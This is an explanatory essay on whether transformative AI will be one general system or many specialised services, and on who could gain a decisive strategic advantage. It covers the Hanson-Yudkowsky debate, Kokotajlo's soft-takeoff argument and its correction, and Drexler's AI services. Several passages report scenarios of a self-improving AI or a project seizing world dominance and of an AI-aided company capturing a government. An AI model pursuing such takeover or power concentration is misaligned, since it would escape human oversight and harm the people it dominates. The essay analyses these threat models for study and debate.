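# Specialised versus general transformative AI, and who gains power from each

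## Specialised, general and transformative AI: what the terms mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A general system, which performs well across most cognitive fields, could cause such a change, and so could a collection of specialised systems that each handle one task or family of tasks.

If one general system is the best at everything, the company or state that controls it leads in every field. If the best systems for software, cyber operations, biology and persuasion are separate, different actors may control them. Whether one actor can then dominate the others depends on how much power a lead in each field gives.

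### Defining transformative AI by its effects

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. He based the definition only on AI's effect on the world and set aside whether a machine might be conscious. The standard was high, since he counted only two comparable transitions in about 10,000 years.

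Because a comparison with the industrial revolution leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three conditions, any one of which is enough. The first is that AI systems can do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then drives the transition. The second is that they can perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. The third is that a technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver. Only the second requires AI to be capable across many kinds of work. An AI that sped up a few important areas of science and was poor at everything else could still qualify, and Karnofsky wanted the term to include such cases.

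The label has caused confusion. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who met the definition misunderstood it, perhaps in part because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds so similar. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found scholars using the term loosely as well, and proposed three levels. All of them involve change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is:

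- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI, in their use of the term, reaches most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- Radically transformative AI shifts the measures of human progress and well-being themselves, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Karnofsky's definition corresponds to the radical level. The narrow level still matters for questions of power. Nuclear weapons, for example, have few uses across the economy but altered relations between the great powers.

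Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also found no clear evidence that any single technology had ever produced radical change alone. Scholars disagree about whether steam power, the obvious candidate, was singularly important. Clusters of technologies, perhaps together with social factors, seem to have caused such change. The two authors argued that AI is arguably less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. Such a cluster could reach even the radical level of change without including a human-level intelligence. Many separate services together, or one human-level system, might perform most economically relevant tasks.

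That argument establishes a possibility but gives little evidence about which would come first. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey on a version of that question, completed by 164 people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The survey distinguished narrow systems, which developers create for one task or class of tasks, from broadly capable systems, in which a single algorithm can do a wide variety of tasks. For the narrow case, respondents forecast when AI systems would collectively be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. In the median forecast, narrow systems had an even chance of covering 90% of those tasks within 25 years, and a broadly capable system had an even chance of doing so within 32.5 years. For 99% of tasks, the median was 50 years for both.

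The wording limits what the gap can show. A single system able to do 90% of human tasks would also satisfy the question about systems taken collectively, so a consistent respondent could not have given a later date for narrow systems than for a broad one. The answers also date from two years before GPT-3, the language model that showed how much developers could gain by scaling up a general system. The researchers asked about narrow systems that cover half of human tasks, but not about a broad system that does the same, because they did not think a broad system that could do only half was feasible. That choice has aged badly, since broad systems with uneven abilities have become the norm.

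### Three meanings of "specialised"

The word "specialised" can refer to how developers built a system, what it turns out to be good at, or who may use it.

A specialised system, in the oldest sense of the term, is built or trained for a single task or family of tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a standard example. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality from 0 to 5. AlphaGo is at level 1 because it has mastered one game and cannot transfer its skill even to closely related ones. A program that mastered board games as a class would be at level 2. The paper places ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot, at level 3 because it handles several different kinds of task, and reserves level 5 for a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive work.

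A general system can also be specialised in the sense that its abilities are uneven, which researchers often call jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure this in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, capping extreme values. The jaggedness index is the spread of these results across tasks. It is zero for a system that is consistently above or consistently below the human average by the same number of standard deviations.

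Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and the index fell to 0.91. It was better at both tasks, and its profile was smoother because it had improved more in visual reasoning, the weaker field. Two tests on one developer's models cannot show whether profiles in general are becoming smoother.

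A single overall score hides this kind of unevenness. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 framework covering ten cognitive domains, scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, at 57%. Despite the rise, long-term memory remained a critical weakness of models at the time.

The third kind of specialisation comes from restricting access. Suppose a developer offers a general model to the public but releases its strongest abilities in one field, say cyber operations, only to a few approved organisations. Both groups then use the same underlying model, but the approved organisations can do more with it in that field. The developer can widen or withdraw that access simply by deciding to, whereas closing a gap in a model's own skills takes research.

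A system built for biology, a general model that happens to excel at biology, and a general model whose biological abilities only one state may use would each give someone a lead in one field. In each case, the strategic question is how much that lead is worth against rivals who are ahead in other fields. The answer may depend on how quickly those rivals can catch up.

### Capability profiles and kinds of lead

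A capability profile lists a skill level for each field. Both AI systems and actors (the companies, states or coalitions that control AI systems) have profiles. An actor's profile can be more even than a single system's, because the actor may run several different systems and also employ people. Running more copies of one model does not make the actor's profile more even, since the copies share the same strengths and weaknesses.

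Fields can be defined in different ways. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. Such lists are short and principled, but Morris and colleagues warn that policymakers may struggle to tell whether a peak in a cognitive skill will have effects in the world. Practical fields such as software or cyber operations are easier to interpret, though nobody has a complete and principled list of them. Practical fields are more useful for comparing power, since it is hard to say what a state would gain from a lead in memory, for example.

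The choice of baseline also matters, because Morris and colleagues compare models with people, whereas a contest for power depends on how actors compare with each other. If two companies' models are both strongest in software and equally good at it, both models have uneven profiles, but neither company has a lead.

Suppose two companies, A and B, work in software and biology. With a day of computing, A can produce nine units of software work or six of biology work, while B can produce three of software or five of biology. A leads in both fields. B nevertheless has a comparative advantage in biology, which means that it gives up less software work for each unit of biology work, 0.6 units compared with 1.5 for A. Both companies can gain if B concentrates on biology and they trade, but A could itself make anything that B has.

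Now suppose B improves until it can produce ten units of biology work a day. Each company then leads in one field. Leading a field in which rivals have no equal capability is an asymmetric advantage, whoever leads in the other fields. Using only its own resources, A can no longer produce biology work as fast as B, and B cannot produce software work as fast as A. To tell which company is stronger, we would also need to know how much software and biology matter in the contest between them, and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

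*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models how a firm's mix of specialists affects its competence. In the model, a coder has a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills in the two fields, a kind of average that is pulled strongly towards the lower number. A firm made up only of coders, or only of writers, has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both has an average skill of 5 in each field and so a competence of 5, almost three times as high, although its members are no more skilled.

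The size of the gain follows from the choice of the harmonic mean, which is an assumption. The example is also about colleagues, so it shows why actors with opposite strengths might want to combine, but not what happens when they are rivals and one can use its strength to damage the other.

### Decisive strategic advantage, and worlds with one dominant actor or several

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, describe it in terms of overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. A lead in a benchmark or a market falls far short of that, and even a lead in every field may not be enough if it is small or brief.

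Whether a lead is decisive depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Dominating rivals may also be much harder than destroying them. A state that can destroy its rivals but cannot stop them from striking back has a deterrent, yet it may be unable to rule them.

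Holding such an advantage is also different from using it. Amadori and colleagues report that, among people who expect the leader in AI to gain one, some imagine a disabling strike on opponents, while others imagine a coalition of democracies using its position to apply diplomatic pressure. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about the relative power of nations, makes a stronger assumption, that several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive advantage at different times without one of them using it to entrench itself. The post distinguishes a unipolar outcome, in which one nation uses its advantage to control the course of the future, from a multipolar one, and includes existential catastrophe as another possibility.

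The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a more abstract term for the single-actor case, "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. A singleton may contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. In a many-actor world, by contrast, several independent agencies remain at the top level and none can overrule the rest.

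Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. A decisive technological lead could produce one, but states could also create one by agreement, or values could converge until they amounted to a single agency. He weighed the benefits of coordination, such as an end to arms races, against the danger that if a singleton goes bad, no rival society is left to compete with it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform.

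The number of dominant actors is a separate matter from the number of AI systems. One state could own the best specialised system in every field and dominate through the collection. Many actors could run the same general model, if its developer published the trained parameters, and none of them would gain a lead from the model itself. Any forecast about power therefore needs a claim about what form AI will take and another about what a lead is worth, and four views combine or stress these claims differently:

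- One general system will lead in every field, and whoever controls it will lead everywhere.
- Transformative AI will consist of many specialised systems that each deliver a bounded task, an arrangement the researcher Eric Drexler calls AI services.
- A lead in one critical field is enough for dominance, if it amounts to what Bostrom calls a superpower, an ability greater than that of the rest of the world combined.
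- Leads in different fields will balance one another, because each leader remains exposed to rivals who are ahead elsewhere.

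## The view that one general system will lead in every field

The argument for a single leader is that if one learning method works for software, biology and persuasion, a developer who improves that method gets a system that is better at all three. The developer can then run many copies of that system and have some of them work on building a better one. On this view, even a short lead may grow until no rival can resist the leader.

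Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, associates the original version with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that version, one project builds one AI that rapidly improves itself and gains a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky defended it against the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in an AI's abilities.

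### From one learning method to a lead everywhere

Yudkowsky's main evidence that one method can serve many fields was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas. Their lineages separated about five million years ago, which he considered too little time for evolution to add much new machinery. Yet only humans practise science, and they do so in every field. He inferred that a modest change in a mind's design can open up many fields.

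Yudkowsky also expected skills in different fields to rest on the same foundations. He argued that it would be strange to find an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs, because the same industries support all three. Research in biology similarly draws on abstract reasoning, long-range planning and the ability to form new hypotheses, so a system that could replace a human biologist should be able to learn many other jobs. He made an exception for tasks like chess, which the computer Deep Blue had mastered by specialised and inhuman means, but he did not expect a group of narrow AI experts that could match humanity only collectively. He was arguing from analogy in 2008, since nobody had yet built a system broad enough to test the claim.

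Easy copying makes breadth more valuable. Training a second surgeon takes years, but a company that has trained a model can start another copy as soon as it has the hardware. Foreign Affairs' *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* describes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, as the equivalent of "millions of brilliant minds" working at the top of their fields. A state with such a system could use copies of it to staff its laboratories, cyber forces and ministries. Copying also helps the leader's rivals. A rival with as many chips can run as many copies of its own, slightly weaker system, or of the leader's system if it steals the model's parameters.

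The last step in the argument is that the leader's advantage grows. Yudkowsky expected AI to become able to improve its own design, with each improvement making the next one easier to find. The leader would reach that point first and pull away. Yudkowsky wrote that the argument would be just as strong if this took two years rather than a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

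The argument depends on this growth, because a general system can be good at everything without leading in every field. Suppose A's system scores five points higher than B's on average, but the gap varies by up to ten points in either direction from field to field. B will still lead in some fields. If A's average lead grows to fifty points and the variation stays the same, A will lead in all of them. A shared learning method makes one actor more likely to lead in several fields, but only a large average lead guarantees a lead in every field.

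### The debate over a few large steps or many small ones

Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

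The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the potential of computers earlier than almost anyone, but the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool usually depends on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

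Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools helped human researchers but left their brains unchanged, while an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the researcher. Hanson doubted that such feedback was special. Better transport, for example, enlarges markets, larger markets allow more specialised firms, and some of those firms improve transport. Economies are full of such loops, and together they usually produce steady exponential growth because people find the easiest improvements first.

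Hanson also looked at who had gained from the three largest accelerations in history. The first humans displaced all their closest rivals. The first farmers spread over perhaps half of the territory that farming eventually covered, while their neighbours copied them in the rest. The first industrial regions gained even less advantage, because they needed trading partners and other regions could copy them. Hanson attributed this trend to information leaking much more easily over time, and he therefore expected the next acceleration to spread across the world. However, three cases are few, and AI might resemble the earliest more than the latest.

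The two men agreed on many of the conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead of the others. A leader tends to gain a wider lead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when past success brings more resources. The lead tends to be narrower when competitors can see each other's work, share standards or buy from one another. Several competitors can also survive if each finds its own niche. The two men disagreed largely about which of these conditions would hold for AI.

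Yudkowsky expected very little sharing. AI projects of the time wrote most of their own code, and none could buy and plug in knowledge that another system had learned. Even two copies of the same program would store the concept of an apple differently if they had learned it separately, and translating between different designs would be harder still. An AI's improvements to itself would therefore stay with it. Hanson thought that this put too much weight on a mind's basic design and too little on the knowledge and routines it has accumulated. He compared a mind to New York. A planner could design a better street layout in the desert, but few people would move there, because most of a city's value comes from what its inhabitants do. In the same way, an AI in a basement would remain far behind the world unless it could inherit what people already know.

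Later developments have supported Yudkowsky on some points and Hanson on others. The leading models are general systems that cover many fields, much as Yudkowsky expected. But they gained much of their ability from enormous quantities of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. Knowledge also passes between systems more easily than Yudkowsky's argument assumed. Developers can use distillation to train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, without translating the stronger model's internal concepts.

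Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario had a small probability and that some people should work on it. He thought others were wrong to treat it as the most likely outcome.

### Hanson's evidence on the size of innovations

By 2019 Hanson was using data to make the argument. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he asks how "lumpy" progress is, or how much of it comes in a few large pieces. If AI progress is very lumpy, one team might find a large piece and jump far ahead, whereas no single discovery can put a team very far ahead if progress comes in many small pieces.

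Hanson's most concrete measure was the number of citations that research papers receive. The most cited papers account for a relatively small share of all citations, and the distribution is much the same in every academic field. He found a similar pattern in studies of innovation. For example, the largest jumps in the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 made up only a small part of the total improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo was a large step but thought it no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. Unlike Yudkowsky, he took the research on human origins as evidence that language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain.

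Hanson also forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away, but his point about lumpiness does not depend on the date. Citations are an imperfect measure because they may reflect how a paper ranks within its field more than how much it adds. If so, the distribution would look the same in a field with huge breakthroughs as in one without any.

A more serious reply is that papers are the wrong thing to count, because a developer can combine many small advances into one large step in a single large training run. If a hundred separate techniques each make training 1% more efficient, a developer that uses all of them gets about 2.7 times as much training from the same hardware (1.01 to the power of 100). No single paper would stand out, yet the new model might be far ahead of the old one. The developer can make the step larger still by spending more on computing. Yudkowsky has pointed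 to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a case in which Google DeepMind combined many pieces and surprised specialists with the result.

The reply shows how research can progress smoothly while an individual developer's abilities rise in jumps, but it does not show that only one developer will make the jump. If several companies know the same hundred techniques and can afford the same hardware, each will take a similar step, perhaps a few months apart. In that case, a large training run gives its owner a temporary lead, and the owner's power depends on how much it can do with that lead before the others catch up.

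### Dominance through gradual progress

Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that a temporary lead could be enough. He assumed for the sake of argument that there would be no sudden jump and that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated that even then there was at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world, whether or not it chose to do so.

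Kokotajlo started from military history. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means winning about 90% of the time. He argued that if countries had similar ratings for war, the strongest country would, on several occasions in the past 300 years, have been at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. He imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910, and noted that new kinds of warship had repeatedly made older fleets obsolete. A 30-year lead in the industrial era would therefore have been decisive. If progress runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and at 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months.

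Kokotajlo then explained how a project could get that far ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish them or keep them secret. The leader can use everything the others publish as well as its own secrets, so it has more ideas to draw on than any single rival. If it also makes discoveries slightly faster, its lead grows. Secrets can still escape through leaks, spies and products that rivals copy. Kokotajlo doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research would, since people and institutions would remain much the same. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still took four more years to produce its own atomic bomb. A project also would not have to sell its secrets to survive if investors or a government were willing to fund it for several years.

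A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose two projects, A and B, each double their stock of ideas every year, and A has 200 ideas when B has 100. A is 100 ideas, or one year, ahead. Three years later A has 1,600 ideas and B has 800, so A's lead has grown to 800 ideas but is still one year. Kokotajlo compared the projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

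That is the favourable case for the leader, in which every project keeps its discoveries private. If most ideas are public, the lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up. Suppose A keeps a fixed stock of 300 private ideas and a rival gains 100 ideas a year, so that A is three years ahead. When progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can close the gap in 0.3 years. By Kokotajlo's estimate, A would then need a lead of three years, ten times what it has. At 100 times the original speed, A would have a lead of 0.03 years and need 0.3, again ten times as much.

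Kokotajlo concluded that the original argument was wrong, and that general progress works strongly against dominance when many projects contribute to it. He still believed that faster progress makes a shorter lead decisive. He also thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead, though he did not explain how he arrived at that figure. Paul Christiano, whose forecast of gradual progress had prompted the original post, agreed that a major country might pull ahead this way but did not expect a company to. Kokotajlo replied that a company might not have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism with AI's help.

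The model also puts all ideas into a single pool, so it doesn't distinguish between fields. A commenter on the review pointed out that actors start with different capabilities and will probably pursue different ones. One actor might then have a broad advantage across many capabilities, while another has an overwhelming advantage in one important capability. Kokotajlo's calculation applies most naturally to the broad advantage.

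### How policy writers use the view

Policy writers usually express the same expectation as a claim about superintelligence. *The AI Balance of Power*, by Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, defines superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. If models continue to improve predictably with scale, as many leaders of AI companies believe they will, such a system could arrive within three to five years and transform geopolitics. Segal adds that this is far from certain.

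The uncertainty is the starting point for Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman ask three questions. Will AI progress towards superintelligence, or will it remain "bounded and jagged", with impressive but uneven abilities that stop improving for a time? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? And is China racing for the most advanced systems, or concentrating on using and imitating existing ones? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. Four of them include superintelligence:

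| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| **Catching up is hard** | A contest between an arms race and a space race, with a possible new Manhattan Project | The United States stands alone at the frontier |
| **Catching up is easy** | Superintelligence spreads widely, and defence and resilience become the priority | The United States has a brief lead that others can soon erase |

Sullivan and Feldman write that a narrow lead could be decisive if progress leads to superintelligence, but in their scheme a lead has much chance of lasting only if catching up is hard. They say an AI's self-improvement could make its owner's lead impossible to overcome, but treat this as an extreme case. If abilities remain bounded and jagged, catching up is hard and China races, they expect a long innovation race with lower stakes. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's observatory, reports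 that Sullivan and Feldman's essay advises governments to choose a most likely case and test their policies against more dangerous ones.

The scheme does not separate how even a system's abilities are from how quickly they improve, but abilities could stay uneven while continuing to improve very quickly. An actor might then gain an enormous lead in one field without having superintelligence as Segal defines it, and the eight worlds do not include that outcome as a separate case.

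Other strategists also prefer to prepare for several outcomes. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*. Political rhetoric is often less conditional. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI wins", and points to a 2025 executive order that compares the national AI effort to the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo instead responds to the danger of a race by proposing delay. According to Lawfare, his later roadmap *AI 2040*, written with many co-authors, sets out how to delay superintelligence and imagines the United States and China being highly transparent with each other about AI research.

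Critics of the AI race doubt that it has a finishing line. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, argues that AI develops continuously, with no single threshold that brings decisive or permanent advantage. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the outcome may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, considers it a mistake to wait for a "messianic" general AI when systems with uneven abilities already offer a significant but perishable first-mover advantage in cyber operations.

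### Where the argument is weakest

The claim that one learning method can serve many fields has held up best, since developers have built general models with a wide range of skills. This does not establish that such a model beats every specialised rival, because that depends on how well skills transfer between fields. The claim about copying is also sound, but copying gives the leader no advantage over a rival with a similar model and hardware.

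The argument is weakest where it infers that a short lead will last or grow. Sullivan and Feldman list several ways a follower might catch up, including espionage, stolen parameters, distillation and better training methods for older hardware. They also explain why a follower might fail to catch up, because the chips, data centres and skilled people behind a model are harder to copy than the model itself. Kokotajlo's correction adds that a leader can keep all its secrets and still see its lead shrink in time if most progress comes from elsewhere.

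The best way to repair this step of the argument is to suppose that AI automates AI research. If the leader's own systems made most of the discoveries and the leader kept them private, outside progress would no longer erode its lead. The lead would not have to grow, because the lead needed for a decisive advantage would shrink as progress sped up. Kokotajlo estimates that the required lead is three years at 10 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, so a constant one-year lead would be too short at that speed, but it would be more than long enough at 100 times.

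The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over China at two to three months but does not explain the basis for this figure. By Kokotajlo's estimate, a lead that short would become decisive only if progress became 120 to 180 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution and the lead did not shrink before then.

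## The view that transformative AI will be many specialised services

The case for a single leader depends heavily on the idea that AI will automate AI research. One can accept that idea and still doubt that a single general system will do the work. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could take over research, and eventually every other human task, as a growing collection of services. Each system would do a bounded job, and one of those jobs would be building new systems. He called this comprehensive AI services.

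By Drexler's definition, the services together would cover everything that an artificial general intelligence could do, at a superhuman level. He disagreed with the single-system view about how those abilities would be organised. His account of who would own the services leaves room for one dominant owner.

### Bounded tasks and broad knowledge

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler's examples include translation, theorem proving, aircraft design, computer hacking and military strategy. Large services use smaller ones. A self-driving car, for instance, has separate components for vision and planning, and one that takes spoken instructions also needs components to recognise and interpret speech.

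A system that performs a bounded task may still know a great deal. A translation system receives one text, returns another and stops, but it would translate better if it also understood chemistry, history and psychology, because people write about those subjects. Drexler concluded that a system could have superhuman knowledge of the world and still do nothing except translate. He expected that if developers select for both quality and efficiency, a component will become more focused on its task and have no spare time for unrelated thoughts, such as how to take over the world.

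This makes it harder to judge an actor's strength from the services it currently offers. A company known only for translation might own a system that is also capable in chemistry, and the company could quickly put that capability to another use.

### Learning kept apart from competence

"Intelligent" can describe a child who learns quickly or an expert who is already competent. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve difficult problems. Drexler observed that learning and competence are closely tied in people, whereas AI developers routinely separate them. They can train a model, fix its parameters and release it, so that customers use a system that stays the same until the next version. A collection of services can therefore keep improving through new versions even though no system in it changes itself.

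Drexler's main example was the self-driving car. Tesla was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and learning from their combined experience. If a thousand cars share their data, the developer gathers experience a thousand times as fast as it could from one car, and can spread the cost of learning over all of them. If a dangerous situation arises once in every 10,000 hours of driving, the fleet would encounter it about every ten hours, and every car could handle it after the next update.

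Drexler used the example to argue against the idea of a machine that learns and improves alone. It also suggests how a provider might keep its lead in one field. He noted that pooling data from many systems can give centralised development a decisive advantage. The provider with the most users gathers the most experience, which helps it improve the service and attract more users. This advantage should be weaker where rivals can get good training data without users, as in board games, where a system can play against itself.

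### AI research as a set of services

Drexler argued that if progress in AI lets developers automate any human task, they can also automate the remaining manual parts of AI research. He expected this to happen piece by piece. Researchers had already used automated search to find better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define the range of options. Even partial automation would help researchers test and combine new ideas faster.

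Making a new service involves interpreting the client's request, proposing a design, building and testing the system, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. Different AI systems could do each of these jobs, while others compete to find faults in the design. Each round of research produces better tools for the next, so progress could accelerate without any system having to rewrite itself.

Drexler also argued that developers would have powerful tools for building AI before they had a dangerous agent, meaning a system that pursues its own goals in the world. This follows from the usual story of an AI takeover, in which a system becomes good at improving AI before it can seize power. Developers could use the tools to make whatever services their customers wanted, and Drexler saw little economic or military reason to confine those tools to a single self-directed machine.

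Drexler did not think these incentives would stop everyone from building a general agent. Many people want to build one for its own sake, and advanced services would make it easier. He expected someone to succeed unless others actively prevented it, but by then the world would already have superhuman services that people could use to study the agent and defend against it.

### How narrow systems could add up to broad ability

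Companies already do things that no individual could. In Drexler's example, different people learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations at the same time, because each subject requires little knowledge of the others. The manager of a chemical plant coordinates these specialists but needs only a small part of what they know. A single AI system that did all the work would need the same divisions internally, where people would find them harder to see. Drexler also expected diminishing returns from extending one system to all of human knowledge.

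Some of his evidence came from a single AI system, a 2017 translation model that contained thousands of small networks called experts. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts had the same design but came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning during training. This arrangement increased the model's capacity a thousandfold, which is good evidence that dividing labour is useful. But the experts were all parts of one model, so this example is not a reason to expect separate products with separate owners.

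A collection of separate systems also needs a way to send each task to the right one. Drexler suggested picturing all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile, and a broader service has a larger tile. Software can represent both the task and the services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and look for a service whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the task's. A common measure is cosine similarity:

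similarity = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

Here q is the vector for the task, k is the vector for a service, and the bars denote length. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for language and the second for chemistry, and a request to translate a chemistry paper has the vector (0.8, 0.6). A general translator at (1, 0) scores 0.8, and a chemistry adviser at (0, 1) scores 0.6. A scientific translator at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.99, so it is selected. Real systems use vectors of tens to thousands of numbers, learned from data. Drexler reported that one search method could find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds, and that Alibaba used it to recommend products.

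No existing service will cover some tasks. For these, Drexler imagined a slower layer of services that can train a new system on demand, and behind it a still slower layer that can carry out AI research. The first client with an unusual task would wait longer and pay more, but later clients could use the finished service. This ability to add services makes the collection general. It also makes the development services the most valuable part of the collection, because their owner can enter new fields.

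### Why many services need not mean many powers

Drexler treated how AI work is structured and who owns it as separate questions. When he wrote, AI research was spread across independent companies and universities, and he did not think automation had to end this. But he thought automation would probably increase the advantages of private tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources. If one group's private tools improved quickly enough, it could get far ahead of its competitors, which would in effect concentrate the strongest capabilities in that group.

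Suppose companies A and B each offer twenty services. A has private development tools that can build a new service in a week, while B needs four weeks. After a year, A has added 52 services and B has added 13. A may then lead in most fields, even though all its systems are specialised. If A also uses its services to improve the development tools, the gap in speed will widen.

Elsewhere Drexler wrote that the world's total AI capacity would greatly exceed that of any single system, and that research capacity would spread widely. This makes it unlikely that one machine could overpower everything around it, but offers less protection against a company or state that owns a large share of the machines.

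Drexler's security plan raises the same issue. He imagined using superhuman services to simulate attacks, design defences with a wide margin of safety, and then watch for and block physical threats. A world prepared this way could live alongside hostile AI agents without being at their mercy. He wanted these security services to be impartial, and acknowledged that the idea raised deep questions about law and political order. Whoever ran them would control surveillance and force on a very large scale, even if each component had a narrow job.

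Drexler therefore treated whether to concentrate or divide capabilities as a policy choice. Concentrating strong capabilities in one place could make them easier to control. Dividing complementary capabilities among several organisations could make those organisations depend on one another and give each a reason to let the others see its work.

### Hanson on the size of a task

Hanson had argued against a sudden leap on the grounds that most innovations are small, and he saw a parallel in Drexler's work. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he described Drexler's report as an argument about the lumpiness of tasks. A task is lumpy if splitting it among several systems would make it much less efficient. Drexler expects most lumps to be small, while his critics expect a few very large ones and fear what a system handling so much might do if it had the wrong values.

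Hanson compared the disagreement to the standard economic question of whether a firm should make something or buy it. A firm does better to make a component itself when the component must fit closely with the firm's main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise it usually does better to buy from a specialist. For example, a carmaker can order tyres from a short specification, but it may want to design the engine and gearbox together.

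The same test applies to AI. A spoken assistant could use one service to turn speech into text and another to answer the text. Text is a simple interface between the two, but it loses the speaker's tone of voice. If tone matters, a single system that handles both steps may work better. Otherwise, separate suppliers can compete to improve each step.

Hanson thought history gave reason to expect many small AI services rather than a few large ones. Marx and Engels predicted that capitalism would end in a few giant firms, but Hanson reported that most scholars now reject the idea that unregulated firms would grow so large. He considered it a similar beginner's mistake to overestimate how easily programmers can build large software systems without internal structure. He argued that people who fear giant AI providers should remove the other things that help technology firms grow, including pooled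 patents, the fixed cost of complying with regulation, and taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

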